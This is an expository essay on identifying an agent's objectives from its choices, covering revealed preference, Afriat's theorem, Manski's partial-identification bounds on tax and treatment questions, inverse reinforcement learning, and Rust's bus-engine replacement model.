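# Inferring an agent's objectives from its choices: what the assumption of optimality buys and what relaxing it costs

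## Choices, objectives and what it means for an objective to be identified

Economists and machine-learning researchers both try to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, a household, a firm or a robot. Economists have long studied what purchases reveal about tastes, which they call revealed preference. Machine-learning researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both groups usually assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards, and then look for an objective that would make its choice a good one.

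Suppose a driver has two roads home and takes the longer one. The driver may like the scenery, dislike the hills on the short road, or dread one of its junctions. Any of these preferences would make the long road the best choice. A driver who is completely indifferent could also choose it, since both roads would be equally good. Or the driver may want only to get home early, but have missed the turning or wrongly believe that the short road is closed. Observing more trips would rule out some of these explanations, but some pairs of explanations imply the same choices on every trip, so no number of trips could distinguish them.

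### The agent's problem

Choices over time need a little notation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and the machine-learning work together and use one framework for both, the Markov decision process. In each period the agent finds itself in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$, and it depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $r(s,a)$, which economists call utility, gives the agent's payoff from the action in that state. The discount factor $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on payoffs one period later. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing, written as the probability of each action in each state. (Economists also use "policy" for what governments do. Here the word means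 the agent's rule.)

In a small example, a machine is either good or worn, and each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. If the owner keeps a good machine, it becomes worn next period with probability 0.5. A worn machine stays worn if kept. Replacing the machine in either state gives a good one next period. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 today if it comes next period and about 0.35 if it comes ten periods from now, and a payoff of 1 in every period from now on adds up to 10. There are four rewards, one for each combination of state (good or worn) and action (keep or replace).

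The value of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from following it:

$$V_\pi(s)=E_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\beta\,r(s_1,a_1)+\beta^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big].$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state $s$, and $E_\pi$ averages over the states and actions that may follow under the policy. An optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible from every state. Searching through whole futures would be hopeless, and the Bellman equation, the central tool of the subject, makes it unnecessary. In words, the value of being in a state is the best available total of today's reward and the discounted value of wherever today's action leads:

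$$V(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\right].$$

For the machine this comes to two lines, one for each state:

$$V(\text{good})=\max\{r(\text{good, keep})+0.9[0.5V(\text{good})+0.5V(\text{worn})],\; r(\text{good, replace})+0.9V(\text{good})\}$$

$$V(\text{worn})=\max\{r(\text{worn, keep})+0.9V(\text{worn}),\; r(\text{worn, replace})+0.9V(\text{good})\}$$

Because $\beta$ is below 1, exactly one pair of values solves these equations for any given rewards. The owner knows the rewards and uses them to compute the values and choose actions, while the observer tries to infer the rewards from those actions.

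Except when actions tie exactly, an optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state, but real people in what looks like the same state do different things. Later theory has to account for this difference. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians usually assume the agent sees something the observer does not, such as a good offer on a new machine that week, so a definite choice looks random to the observer. The most common version of this idea leads to logit choice, in which the probability of an action rises with the exponential of its value.

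### Identification

If an observer sees the owner replace a worn machine on 15 of 20 occasions, the estimated probability of replacement is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.1. After 20,000 occasions with the same proportion of replacements, the standard error is about 0.003. More observations reduce this sampling error, whereas identification concerns the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949 and, as *A general theory of identification* (2020) recounts, distinguished the variability of finite samples from the limits of inference "even from an infinite number of observations".

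The textbook case is supply and demand. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) traces it to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, produced by shifts in demand. More records of prices and quantities would have made the estimate of the curve more precise, but would not have shown whether it was a supply curve or a demand curve.

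Lewbel's general definitions use three things: the facts that unlimited data would reveal, the unknown that the researcher wants to learn, and a model, meaning every restriction the researcher is willing to impose on how the data arise. Two values of the unknown are observationally equivalent if, under the model, both could have produced the same facts. The unknown is point identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. The identified set contains every value observationally equivalent to the true one, and point identification is the case in which that set has a single member.

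In the problem of inferring objectives, the facts are the agent's policy and the transition probabilities, and the unknown is the reward function. The model includes a behavioural model, an assumption about how an objective turns into behaviour. Write $f(r)$ for the policies that the behavioural model allows an agent with reward $r$, holding $\beta$ and $p$ fixed. The identified set is then

$$\mathcal{R}_f(\pi)=\{\,r : \pi\in f(r)\,\}.$$

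The definition allows for several policies because an indifferent agent has more than one optimal policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so under exact optimality it belongs to the identified set whatever the agent does. Rawat and Rust describe the identification problem as whether the map from objectives to behaviour can be inverted to recover a unique objective. Theorems in both literatures show that it cannot without further restrictions.

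Choices can narrow down an objective without identifying it uniquely. If the driver takes a road that is ten minutes longer but avoids a £2 toll, and only time and money matter, then ten minutes are worth at most £2 to that driver, and the identified set runs from zero to £2. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines partial identification as the case where the data and assumptions confine the unknown to a set smaller than the logical range of possibilities but larger than a point. According to the same paper, researchers for most of the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing, and added assumptions until one answer remained, even when those assumptions were hard to defend. The newer practice, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) surveys, is to impose only credible assumptions and report the whole set. That set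 need not be an interval, but it should be sharp, which *Partial Identification under Imperfect Measurement* (2026) defines as containing exactly the values that have some explanation compatible with the data.

Weakening an assumption has a simple effect in these terms. If the observer will say only that the agent follows some behavioural model in a family $\mathcal{F}$, the identified set becomes the union of the sets for the members:

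$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}(\pi)=\bigcup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathcal{R}_f(\pi).$$

Enlarging the family can never shrink the union. How much the union grows depends on the assumption, and in some cases it grows to include every reward function.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

This matters because a record of behaviour does not serve every purpose. The best-known argument for this is the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised the large statistical models that economists then used to compare government policies. Those models consisted of estimated rules of behaviour, such as how much households consume out of a given income. Lucas argued that such rules are agents' best responses to their circumstances, so a change in circumstances changes the rules, and a model that holds the old rules fixed will mislead. A good forecasting record does not show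 that a model will work in new circumstances, because the record comes from the old ones. Lucas accepted that this problem seldom matters for short-term forecasting.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates had treated any credit as permanent. A temporary credit gives firms a much stronger reason to buy at once, since equipment bought at a discount this year will be worth its full price next year. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14%, depreciation of 15% a year, and a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. When the credit came on, its effect on desired capital was about 4.5 times what the permanent-credit method implied. In the extreme case of a frequent but always fleeting credit, the ratio was about seven. Lucas warned that these ratios assume firms adjust fully within a year and would probably be smaller with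 realistic delays, but an error of that order is too large to ignore.

The machine example illustrates the same point. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner's reward is 1 for running a good machine, 0 for running a worn one and −3 for replacing. A fresh machine earns 1 in its first period, and each later period counts for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the one before, so its earnings add up to 1/0.55, or about 1.82. They start one period after the purchase, so at the time of purchase they are worth 0.9 times that, or about 1.64. This is less than the 3 lost by replacing, so the owner leaves worn machines in place. If the manufacturer then improves the machine so that a good one wears out with probability 0.1, the sum becomes 1/0.19, or about 5.26, which is worth 4.74 at the time of purchase, and the owner starts to replace worn machines. An observer who knew only the old policy would have predicted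 that the owner would still leave worn machines in place, while one who knew the rewards would have predicted the change.

Economists call whatever stays fixed through such a change "structure". In structural estimation, researchers fit a model of the agent's objective, beliefs and constraints, hoping that these stay fixed. In reduced-form estimation, they summarise the behaviour itself, or how it responds to something that has varied in the past. Reduced-form estimation is often enough. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, give the example of hours of work. If wages have varied for reasons unrelated to workers' tastes, a researcher can measure the effect of wages on hours directly, without modelling utility. To predict how people would respond to an income tax with complicated brackets that has never been levied, the researcher has no past variation to measure and may well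 need the full model.

Whether structural models deliver on this promise is less settled than the logic suggests. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, considered the question open despite being a practitioner of the method, because it had few clear successes in actual policy-making. There may be no parameters that truly stay fixed. The best evidence Rust cites in favor of structural models is a single demanding test of Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin's model of schooling and fertility in Mexican households. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model only on families who had not been offered a school attendance subsidy, and it forecast the subsidy's effect on the other families reasonably well.

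Another reason to infer people's objectives is to assess their welfare, because even an accurate forecast of what they will do leaves open whether they will be better off. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so there is little history from which to extrapolate. Rawat and Rust describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then simulated other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol raised the welfare of most citizens, increased revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The welfare gain could not have been calculated without the estimated rewards.

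Machine-learning researchers came to the problem from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward and the machine learns by trial and error to earn it. This works when the reward is obvious, such as winning at chess, but for most tasks the reward is much harder to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how a driver should trade speed against following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had proposed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) to infer the reward from observed optimal behaviour instead. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and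 improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Imitation learning, the alternative to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), copies the map from states to actions without assuming that the actions are good. It is roughly analogous to reduced-form estimation, with IRL analogous to structural estimation, and it is similarly vulnerable to changes in the environment. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a slight change is likely to make a copied policy unusable, whereas the reward function carries over.

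A recovered reward carries over to a new environment if it is the right one, but some purposes don't require the right one. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. If a learner's totals lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert without anyone discovering $w$. But the totals depend on the transition probabilities, so the guarantee holds only in the environment where the expert drove. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025)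 makes the more general point that many studies could ignore the multiplicity of possible rewards because all the candidate rewards served the intended use equally well, and that the trouble appeared when researchers moved a recovered reward to a new environment.

### The assumptions in the inference

Choices reveal payoffs only relative to what the observer assumes about everything else. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people travel, warns that the estimated reward can absorb whatever the observer leaves out, so a mistaken belief or a hidden constraint may look like a preference. Galiani and Pantano identify two central assumptions of the traditional structural approach, that the researcher has specified the agent's objective correctly and that the agent finds the best way to achieve it. A structural model does not have to make either assumption. Rust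 points out that the class also includes models of agents with subjective beliefs or inconsistent plans, so an economist can drop optimality and still estimate an objective, provided that another definite assumption replaces it. In the case of the machine's owner, the usual inference rests on five assumptions, any of which might be false.

1. Optimal choice: the owner takes the action with the highest value, and does not replace machines out of habit or because a neighbour did.
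2. Correct beliefs: the owner knows that a good machine wears out with probability 0.5. Economists call the general assumption rational expectations. An owner who thinks new machines fall apart at once will hang on to a worn one, and will look like someone who finds replacement expensive.
3. Constant discounting: the weight of 0.9 applies between any two neighbouring periods. An owner who gives the present special weight may intend, every week, to replace the machine next week.
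4. Full attention: the owner notices that the machine is worn, and considers replacing it.
5. A known form of error: where the owner's choices vary in the same state, the observer knows the probability distribution of whatever makes them vary.

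## What one-off choices reveal: revealed preference and Manski's bounds

The machine's owner has to think ahead, which complicates the inference. A one-off choice shows more plainly what an observer can learn from assuming optimality alone. Suppose a diner orders the fish from a menu of fish, beef, pasta and soup. If the diner chose optimally, the fish is at least as good for that diner as each of the other dishes, but the observer learns nothing about how the diner ranks the other three. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, credit this point to Paul Samuelson, who pioneered the study of revealed preference in 1938. Of the 24 ways to rank four dishes without ties, six put the fish first, and all six fit the choice.

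Because a choice shows only a weak preference, complete indifference would fit any choices, as it fitted either road home. No record of choices can therefore refute optimality unless the observer limits indifference. Economists usually do this by assuming that more is better. If a shopper could have bought another basket of goods with money to spare, they could have bought that basket and a little extra, so the basket they chose must be strictly better than the other. Under this assumption, choices can contradict one another and so refute optimality.

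### Budgets and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on apples and bread. In week one an apple costs £1 and a loaf £2, and the shopper buys 8 apples and 1 loaf. In week two the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. The week-two basket would have cost only £8 in week one, so the shopper strictly prefers 8 apples and 1 loaf to 4 apples and 2 loaves. The week-one basket would have cost £17 in week two, so the week-two choice does not contradict that preference.

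Now suppose the shopper instead buys 2 apples and 4 loaves in week one, which also costs £10. Each week's basket would have cost £8 in the other week, so each week the shopper could have bought the other basket and kept £2. No stable preference in which more is better can explain both choices.

With many observations, the contradiction may run through a longer chain of comparisons, and the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such contradictions. Let $p^t$ be the prices at observation $t$ and $x^t$ the basket bought, so that the shopper spent $p^t\cdot x^t$. Basket $x^t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x$ if $p^t\cdot x\le p^t\cdot x^t$, meaning the shopper could have afforded $x$ instead. GARP requires that if a chain of these comparisons leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$, then $x^t$ cost at least as much as $x^s$ at prices $p^s$.

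Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all that optimality implies for a finite record of purchases. Some more-is-better utility function explains the record if and only if the record satisfies GARP, and both hold if and only if there are numbers $U^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that

$$U^s\le U^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\quad\text{for every pair of observations } s,t.$$

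Here $U^t$ is the utility of the basket bought at $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is what an extra pound was worth to the shopper then. The inequality means that switching from one basket to another cannot raise utility by more than the extra cost multiplied by the value of a pound. For the consistent shopper, the two inequalities are $U^2\le U^1-2\lambda^1$ and $U^1\le U^2+7\lambda^2$, which are easy to satisfy. For the inconsistent shopper, they are $U^2\le U^1-2\lambda^1$ and $U^1\le U^2-2\lambda^2$. Adding these gives $0\le-2(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$s are positive.

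Any solution of the inequalities also yields a complete utility function,

$$U(x)=\min_t\big[U^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\big],$$

and different solutions yield different preferences. For the consistent shopper, set $U^2=0$ and both $\lambda$s to 1. Then $U^1$ can be anything from 2 to 7. Consider a basket of 5 apples and 4 loaves, which the shopper could not have afforded in either week. It has a utility of 4 in both extreme cases. With $U^1=2$ the shopper would rather have it than the week-one basket, and with $U^1=7$ the shopper would rather not. Two weeks of optimal shopping leave that comparison open.

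The function above is concave, meaning roughly that the shopper likes variety and gains less and less from extra amounts. It exists whenever any more-is-better utility fits the purchases, so no finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets can show that a shopper's utility is not concave. Real records sometimes fail GARP by a small margin, and Afriat proposed an efficiency index to measure that margin.

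Afriat's result tests optimality, but a researcher who wants to estimate a preference also needs to know whether the preferences that fit the observed choices converge to the true one as choices accumulate. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) shows that they may not. In one example, a subject always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter asks about pairs of fractions strictly between those limits. After any finite number of answers, some continuous preference fits them all but ranks 0 above 1. An infinite list of answers would rule out any such preference. Assuming that the subject prefers more to less, which is also what made optimality testable, restores convergence under fairly general conditions. Utility functions are harder to learn, and the paper guarantees convergence only for a carefully selected sequence of fitted utilities.

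### Manski's programme

Most applied economists deal with this indeterminacy by assuming a particular form for utility, which leaves a few parameters to estimate. The econometrician Charles Manski has worked for several decades on an alternative, which is to report the whole identified set. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* dates this work from 1989. The researcher starts with assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute, then adds stronger ones one at a time, recomputing the set after each, so that readers can see how much each assumption contributes to the conclusion. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) called the trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of ..."

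*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* illustrates the method with a medical example. Researchers want to know what share of patients would survive if everyone received a certain treatment. They have records from three clinicians, each of whom gave it to only some patients. The other patients might all have survived with the treatment or all have died, so each clinician's records give an interval as wide as the share of patients who went without it. The intervals are 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the researchers assume that survival under the treatment would be the same among all three clinicians' patients, the answer must lie in all three intervals. That leaves 0.5 to 0.6, and the narrowest interval, 0.4 to 0.7, doesn't affect this result.

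This large gain in precision comes entirely from the assumption that the three groups of patients are alike. If one clinician attracts sicker patients, the true figure may lie outside the narrow interval. If the three intervals had not overlapped, the researchers would have known that the assumption was false. The overlap is weaker evidence, because groups that differ can easily produce overlapping intervals.

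Manski's law of decreasing credibility ranks a stronger set of assumptions as less credible than a weaker one, but it doesn't measure how much credibility each extra assumption takes away. *Coping with Inductive Risk* accepts that credibility is subjective and may have no deep definition, so two researchers can agree on every interval and still disagree about which one to believe.

### Income, leisure and a new tax

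Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, applied this approach to how people would change their hours of work under a different income tax. Theory does not settle even the direction of the change. A higher tax makes an hour of work less rewarding, which is a reason to work less, but it also leaves people poorer, which is a reason to work more. Recent empirical studies mostly conclude that higher taxes reduce work. Manski suspects that the models put the conclusion there, because they usually assume that hours move in one direction as take-home pay rises and that everyone in a broad demographic group responds alike. (In the 1920s, prominent economists were confident of the opposite effect.)

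The analysis assumes only that people want more income and more leisure. In one illustration, the present tax is 15% on the first $50,000 of income and 25% above that, and the government proposes a flat 20%. Someone who earns $100,000 owes the same under both taxes. Under the flat tax, people who earn more than that owe less, and people who earn less owe more.

Suppose someone who would earn $150,000 for full-time work now works three quarters of full time. That leaves $89,375 after tax at present and would leave $90,000 under the flat tax, so the person would be better off. Half-time work leaves $61,250 at present and would leave $60,000. The person has already turned down half-time work at $61,250, so they will not switch to it when it pays less and their current hours pay more. The same reasoning rules out any schedule that brings in less than $100,000 before tax, so the person will keep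 working at least two thirds of full time.

The argument fails for a colleague on the same wage who now works half-time. The flat tax makes this person's current position worse and full-time work more attractive. The colleague might work more, less or the same, and any of these would be consistent with a more-is-better preference. The argument also gives no prediction for people who would earn less than $100,000 even at full time. The flat tax takes more from them whatever hours they work, so they will be worse off, but they might work more or less. In general, one observed choice lets us rule out some behaviour under a new tax only if the two tax schedules cross and the person's current income is on the side of the crossing where the new tax is lower. If the new tax is higher at every income, the schedules don't cross, so assuming that more is better is not enough to predict whether a general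 tax rise would make people work more or less.

Even where the argument works, it seldom shows whether someone will work more or less. The person working three quarters of full time might go up to full time or down to two thirds. Manski finds that, apart from people who already work all or none of the time, the direction is predictable only for someone whose current hours are exactly at the crossing.

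### What assumptions about a population add

Data on many people help if the observer is willing to relate their preferences to one another. Jacob Marschak took an early step in 1960. According to Manski and Sheshinski, he assumed only that nobody is exactly indifferent between options, and derived sharp bounds on some unobserved choice shares. Suppose 50% of commuters take the bus, 30% drive and 20% take the train, and then the train closes. Those who took the bus still prefer it to driving, and each train passenger could switch to either, so the bus will carry between 50% and 70%. A simple logit model in which all commuters share the same average tastes would predict exactly 62.5%, because the form of error it assumes keeps the ratio of bus users to drivers at five to three.

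Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. The researcher lists every type of person the assumptions allow, uses the observed choice shares to limit how common each type can be, and then adds up what the types would choose in a new situation. For choices between two options, Bhattacharya (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, similarly seeks to predict demand and welfare from rationality alone, with no assumed functional form.

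In the tax problem, a type is a ranking of combinations of income and leisure. Eight combinations can be ranked in 40,320 ways without ties. In Manski's illustration, the assumption that more income and leisure are better eliminates all but 53 of these rankings. The share of the population that holds each remaining ranking is unknown. Each observed share of people who choose certain hours is a sum of those unknown shares, which gives a linear equation. Linear programming can then find the smallest and largest tax revenue consistent with all the equations.

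Manski tested the method on an artificial population with a wage distribution roughly like that of American men in 2011. People can work full time, three-quarters time, half time or not at all. The present tax is 20% on income up to $100,000 and 30% on income above that, and the proposal is a flat 25%. Because the population is artificial, we know the true revenue per person, which is $7,652 under the present tax and would be $9,211 under the proposal. An observer who did not know people's preferences would arrive at the following ranges.

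| Information and assumptions, each row added to those above | Revenue per person under the flat tax |
|---|---|
| Wages only | $0 to $18,969 |
| Present hours observed, and more is better | $593 to $18,969 |
| Same distribution of preferences within each of two wage groups | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's utility has the CES form | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Same elasticity of substitution within each wage group | None: the data contradict the assumptions |

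Data on hours worked and the assumption that more is better are almost no use here. The two taxes are equal at an income of $200,000, and only 5% of this population could earn that much. For everyone else the flat tax is higher at any hours of work, so their present choices don't help predict how they would respond to it. The basic assumption would have been more useful if the taxes had crossed in the middle of the wage distribution.

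The next row assumes that preferences are distributed in the same way among people who earn up to $200,000 at full time, and likewise among those who earn more. People on different wages face different menus, so the choices of some now help to reveal what others would do. This removes more than two fifths of the range. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, a standard family of utility functions,

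$$U(Y,L)=\big[\alpha Y^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho},$$

in which $Y$ is income (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), $L$ is leisure, $\alpha$ is the weight on income, and $\rho$ determines how readily the person trades one for the other. People may differ in both $\alpha$ and $\rho$. This assumption shrinks the range by about two thirds, yet the range still includes the present revenue of $7,652. Even an observer who knew the form of everyone's utility could not say whether the reform would raise or lose money.

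The last row uses an assumption common in applied studies, that people in a group share the same $\rho$. It is false in this population, and we can tell from the data because no distribution of preferences with a shared $\rho$ could have produced the choices observed in the higher wage group. But a false assumption can also be consistent with the data. The CES assumption fits here because Manski gave the population CES preferences, but the choices of a real population without CES preferences might fit it equally well.

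Welfare is harder to judge than revenue. The experiment allows 21,311 different CES preferences, but under the two taxes they produce only 108 distinct patterns of hours worked among the lower earners and 99 among the higher earners. Preferences that produce the same pattern are observationally equivalent, so the observer can predict revenue without telling them apart. But people with these preferences may gain or lose different amounts from the reform, so a government that wants to add up gains and losses must distinguish between them.

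Manski concludes that "we lack the knowledge of preferences necessary to credibly evaluate income tax policies". A single artificial population cannot establish such a general conclusion, although Manski considers the population typical and points out that more realistic models of work, with careers and uncertainty, have even more unknowns. He doesn't expect better theory to help and hopes for richer data instead. A government could vary taxes at random, as American experiments did in the 1970s, or researchers could observe the same person under several wages or taxes. They could also ask people what they would do in hypothetical cases, though answers depend on how people imagine the case.

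### What rationality itself is worth

The tax analysis assumes that people choose optimally and treats their preferences as unknown. Reversing the two isolates what optimality contributes. Suppose the observer knows that everyone wants a successful treatment, but not how well people pursue that goal. Trials have shown that treatment A works for 60% of people and treatment B for 50%. People now choose between the two, and the observer wants to predict the share who will choose a treatment that works for them.

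The trials don't determine the share of people for whom both treatments would work, because no participant received both. Let $q$ be that share. The shares of the other groups follow from $q$ and the trial results.

| Which treatments work | Share | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $q$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Only A | $0.6-q$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only B | $0.5-q$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Neither | $q-0.1$ | 0 | 0.4 |

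No share can be negative, so $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If everyone chooses correctly, treatment fails only for the people whom neither treatment would help, so the success rate is $1-(q-0.1)=1.1-q$, which lies between 0.6 and 1.

Without any assumption about rationality, the worst case is that everyone for whom only one treatment works picks the other one. Treatment then succeeds only for the people for whom both work, a share $q$ that may be as low as 0.1. The best case is still a success rate of 1, and mixtures of good and bad choosers can produce any rate in between, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 1. Assuming optimality raises the lower limit by 0.5 and leaves the upper limit unchanged.

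The lower limit of 0.6 requires people to have correct beliefs about the odds, but not to know which treatment will work for them. People who know only the two success rates will take A, and 60% of them will succeed. If they use further information correctly, it cannot lower that rate. But people who wrongly believe B is better for them can pull the rate below 0.6.

In *The Mixing Problem in Program Evaluation* (1993, final version 1997), Manski studied the general problem of predicting outcomes when treatment varies from person to person. Manski and Sheshinski restate the bound for this case. If $C$ is the sum of the two treatments' success rates, the success rate under free choice lies between $\max(0,C-1)$ and $\min(C,1)$. The interval is widest when $C$ is near 1, as it is here. If each treatment worked for 95% of people, the interval would be 0.9 to 1, so it would matter little whether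 people chose well.

Manski (1993), in *What Do Controlled Experiments Reveal about Outcomes When Treatments Vary?*, worked through a real case. The Perry Preschool Project gave intensive early schooling to a random group of Black children in Michigan from 1962. By age 19, 67% of them had finished high school, against 49% of a comparison group. If some children received the programme and others did not, and nobody knew how the choice was made, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. If every child received whichever option was better for that child, it would be at least 67%. Assuming also that a child's result with the programme is statistically independent of the result without it reduces the range to a single figure, 83%. Assuming instead that the programme never harms a child's chances would give 67%. Both assumptions yield an exact answer, and the trial's results cannot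 decide between them. (The groups had only about 60 children each, so sampling error comes on top of all this.)

Manski and Sheshinski argue that the difficulty becomes qualitatively worse once people may choose badly. If someone takes B, an observer can't tell from the choice whether B works better for that person or the person made a mistake. They make this point against economists who claim to know which paternalistic policies would be best. The same problem arises if people overlook some of their options.

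### The complaint that bounds are too wide

A range from 0.1 to 1, or from $593 to $18,969, is little use to anyone who has to set a budget. Statisticians raised this complaint long before Manski. *Coping with Inductive Risk* recounts that in 1954 William Cochran and two colleagues proposed worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers, and that Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Many economists still think that research is worthwhile only if it ends in a single estimate. Milton Friedman similarly recommended in 1953 that researchers choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well by their simplicity and fruitfulness, though he admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary.

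Manski replies that precision gained from unsupported assumptions is not knowledge. If credible assumptions leave a wide range of answers, reporting a narrower range overstates what the researcher knows. *Coping with Inductive Risk* adds that Friedman never explained why a scientist must pick one hypothesis instead of reporting what each one predicts. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) applies the criticism to both main schools of applied economics. He argues that structural researchers have adopted untenably strong assumptions to get exact answers, while their critics have often limited themselves to questions that experiments can answer exactly, even if no policy depends on them.

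The reply is convincing about what researchers should report, but it does not help the person with the budget, who has to choose a figure. Manski answers that a decision-maker can act sensibly without knowing where in the range the truth lies, for instance by minimising the largest possible regret. Observers could also narrow the range with an assumption much weaker than perfect rationality. The worst case in the treatment problem requires everyone who could make a mistake to make it, which few observers would find plausible. If at least half of the people for whom only one treatment works choose that treatment, the success rate is at least $q+\tfrac12(1.1-2q)=0.55$, whatever the overlap. That assumption still needs evidence, but it is far easier to defend than the claim that nobody makes mistakes, and it raises the lower limit by nine tenths as much as perfect rationality does.

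## How an objective is computed from sequential choices when the agent is assumed optimal

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month between December 1974 and May 1985, he decided which buses should get a new engine. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) uses these decisions to infer what he thought it cost to run an ageing engine. His problem resembles the machine owner's. The state is the mileage since the last new engine, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it.

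If only mileage matters and Zurcher is exactly optimal, he keeps every engine below some threshold mileage and replaces every engine above it. But among 37 buses of one model, all bought in 1975, replacements happened at anything from 121,300 to 387,300 miles, so no single threshold fits the records.

One common fix is to compute the optimal action and add a random error to it. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it describes someone who plans perfectly and then departs from the plan at random. Rust assumed instead that Zurcher always made the best choice but knew things that the records leave out. For example, a driver may have reported that a bus was running smoothly, or every bay in the workshop may have been full.

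### From unseen payoffs to logit choice

Daniel McFadden had used the same idea for one-off choices in 1973. In Rust's version the payoff from action $a$ is $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where the agent sees the shock $\varepsilon(a)$ before choosing and the observer never sees it. Let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$, averaged over the shocks, and let

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')$$

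be the value of an action before its shock. The agent takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$.

To get formulas from this, Rust assumed that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme-value distribution. A Gumbel variable centred at $\nu$ falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{\nu-x})$. The best available total falls below $x$ only if every total does, so the probabilities multiply:

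$$P\Big(\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)]\le x\Big)=\prod_a\exp\big(-e^{Q(s,a)-x}\big)=\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

This is another Gumbel distribution, centred at the logarithm of the sum. If the shocks average zero (which only shifts everything by a constant), the mean of the best total is that logarithm, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big\{r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big\}.$$

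This is the smoothed Bellman equation, in which a log of summed exponentials replaces the maximum. The choice probabilities come from a similar calculation. Action $a$ wins with total $x$ if its own total equals $x$ and all the others are lower, and adding up over every $x$ gives

$$\pi(a|s)=\int e^{Q(s,a)-x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}\Big)dx=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

which is logit choice. The shocks have a fixed spread in these formulas (a standard deviation of 1.28), so rewards come out in units of that spread. As rewards grow relative to the shocks, behaviour approaches exact optimality.

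In the machine example, the owner's rewards are 1 for running a good machine, 0 for running a worn one and −3 for replacing. Without shocks, the owner never replaces, and a good machine is worth 1.82. With shocks, the smoothed equation implies that the owner replaces a worn machine 16.7% of the time and a good one 3.55% of the time. A good machine is then worth 3.38, because the owner can take advantage of whichever action is unusually attractive that period.

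These formulas depend on two strong assumptions about the shocks. The first is that they follow a particular distribution. If they were normally distributed, for instance, there would be no such formulas, and the observer would have to approximate the integrals numerically. Rust also assumed that, given the mileage, each month's shocks are independent of earlier ones, which rules out a fault that Zurcher knows about and tolerates for half a year.

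### Solving the agent's problem for every guess

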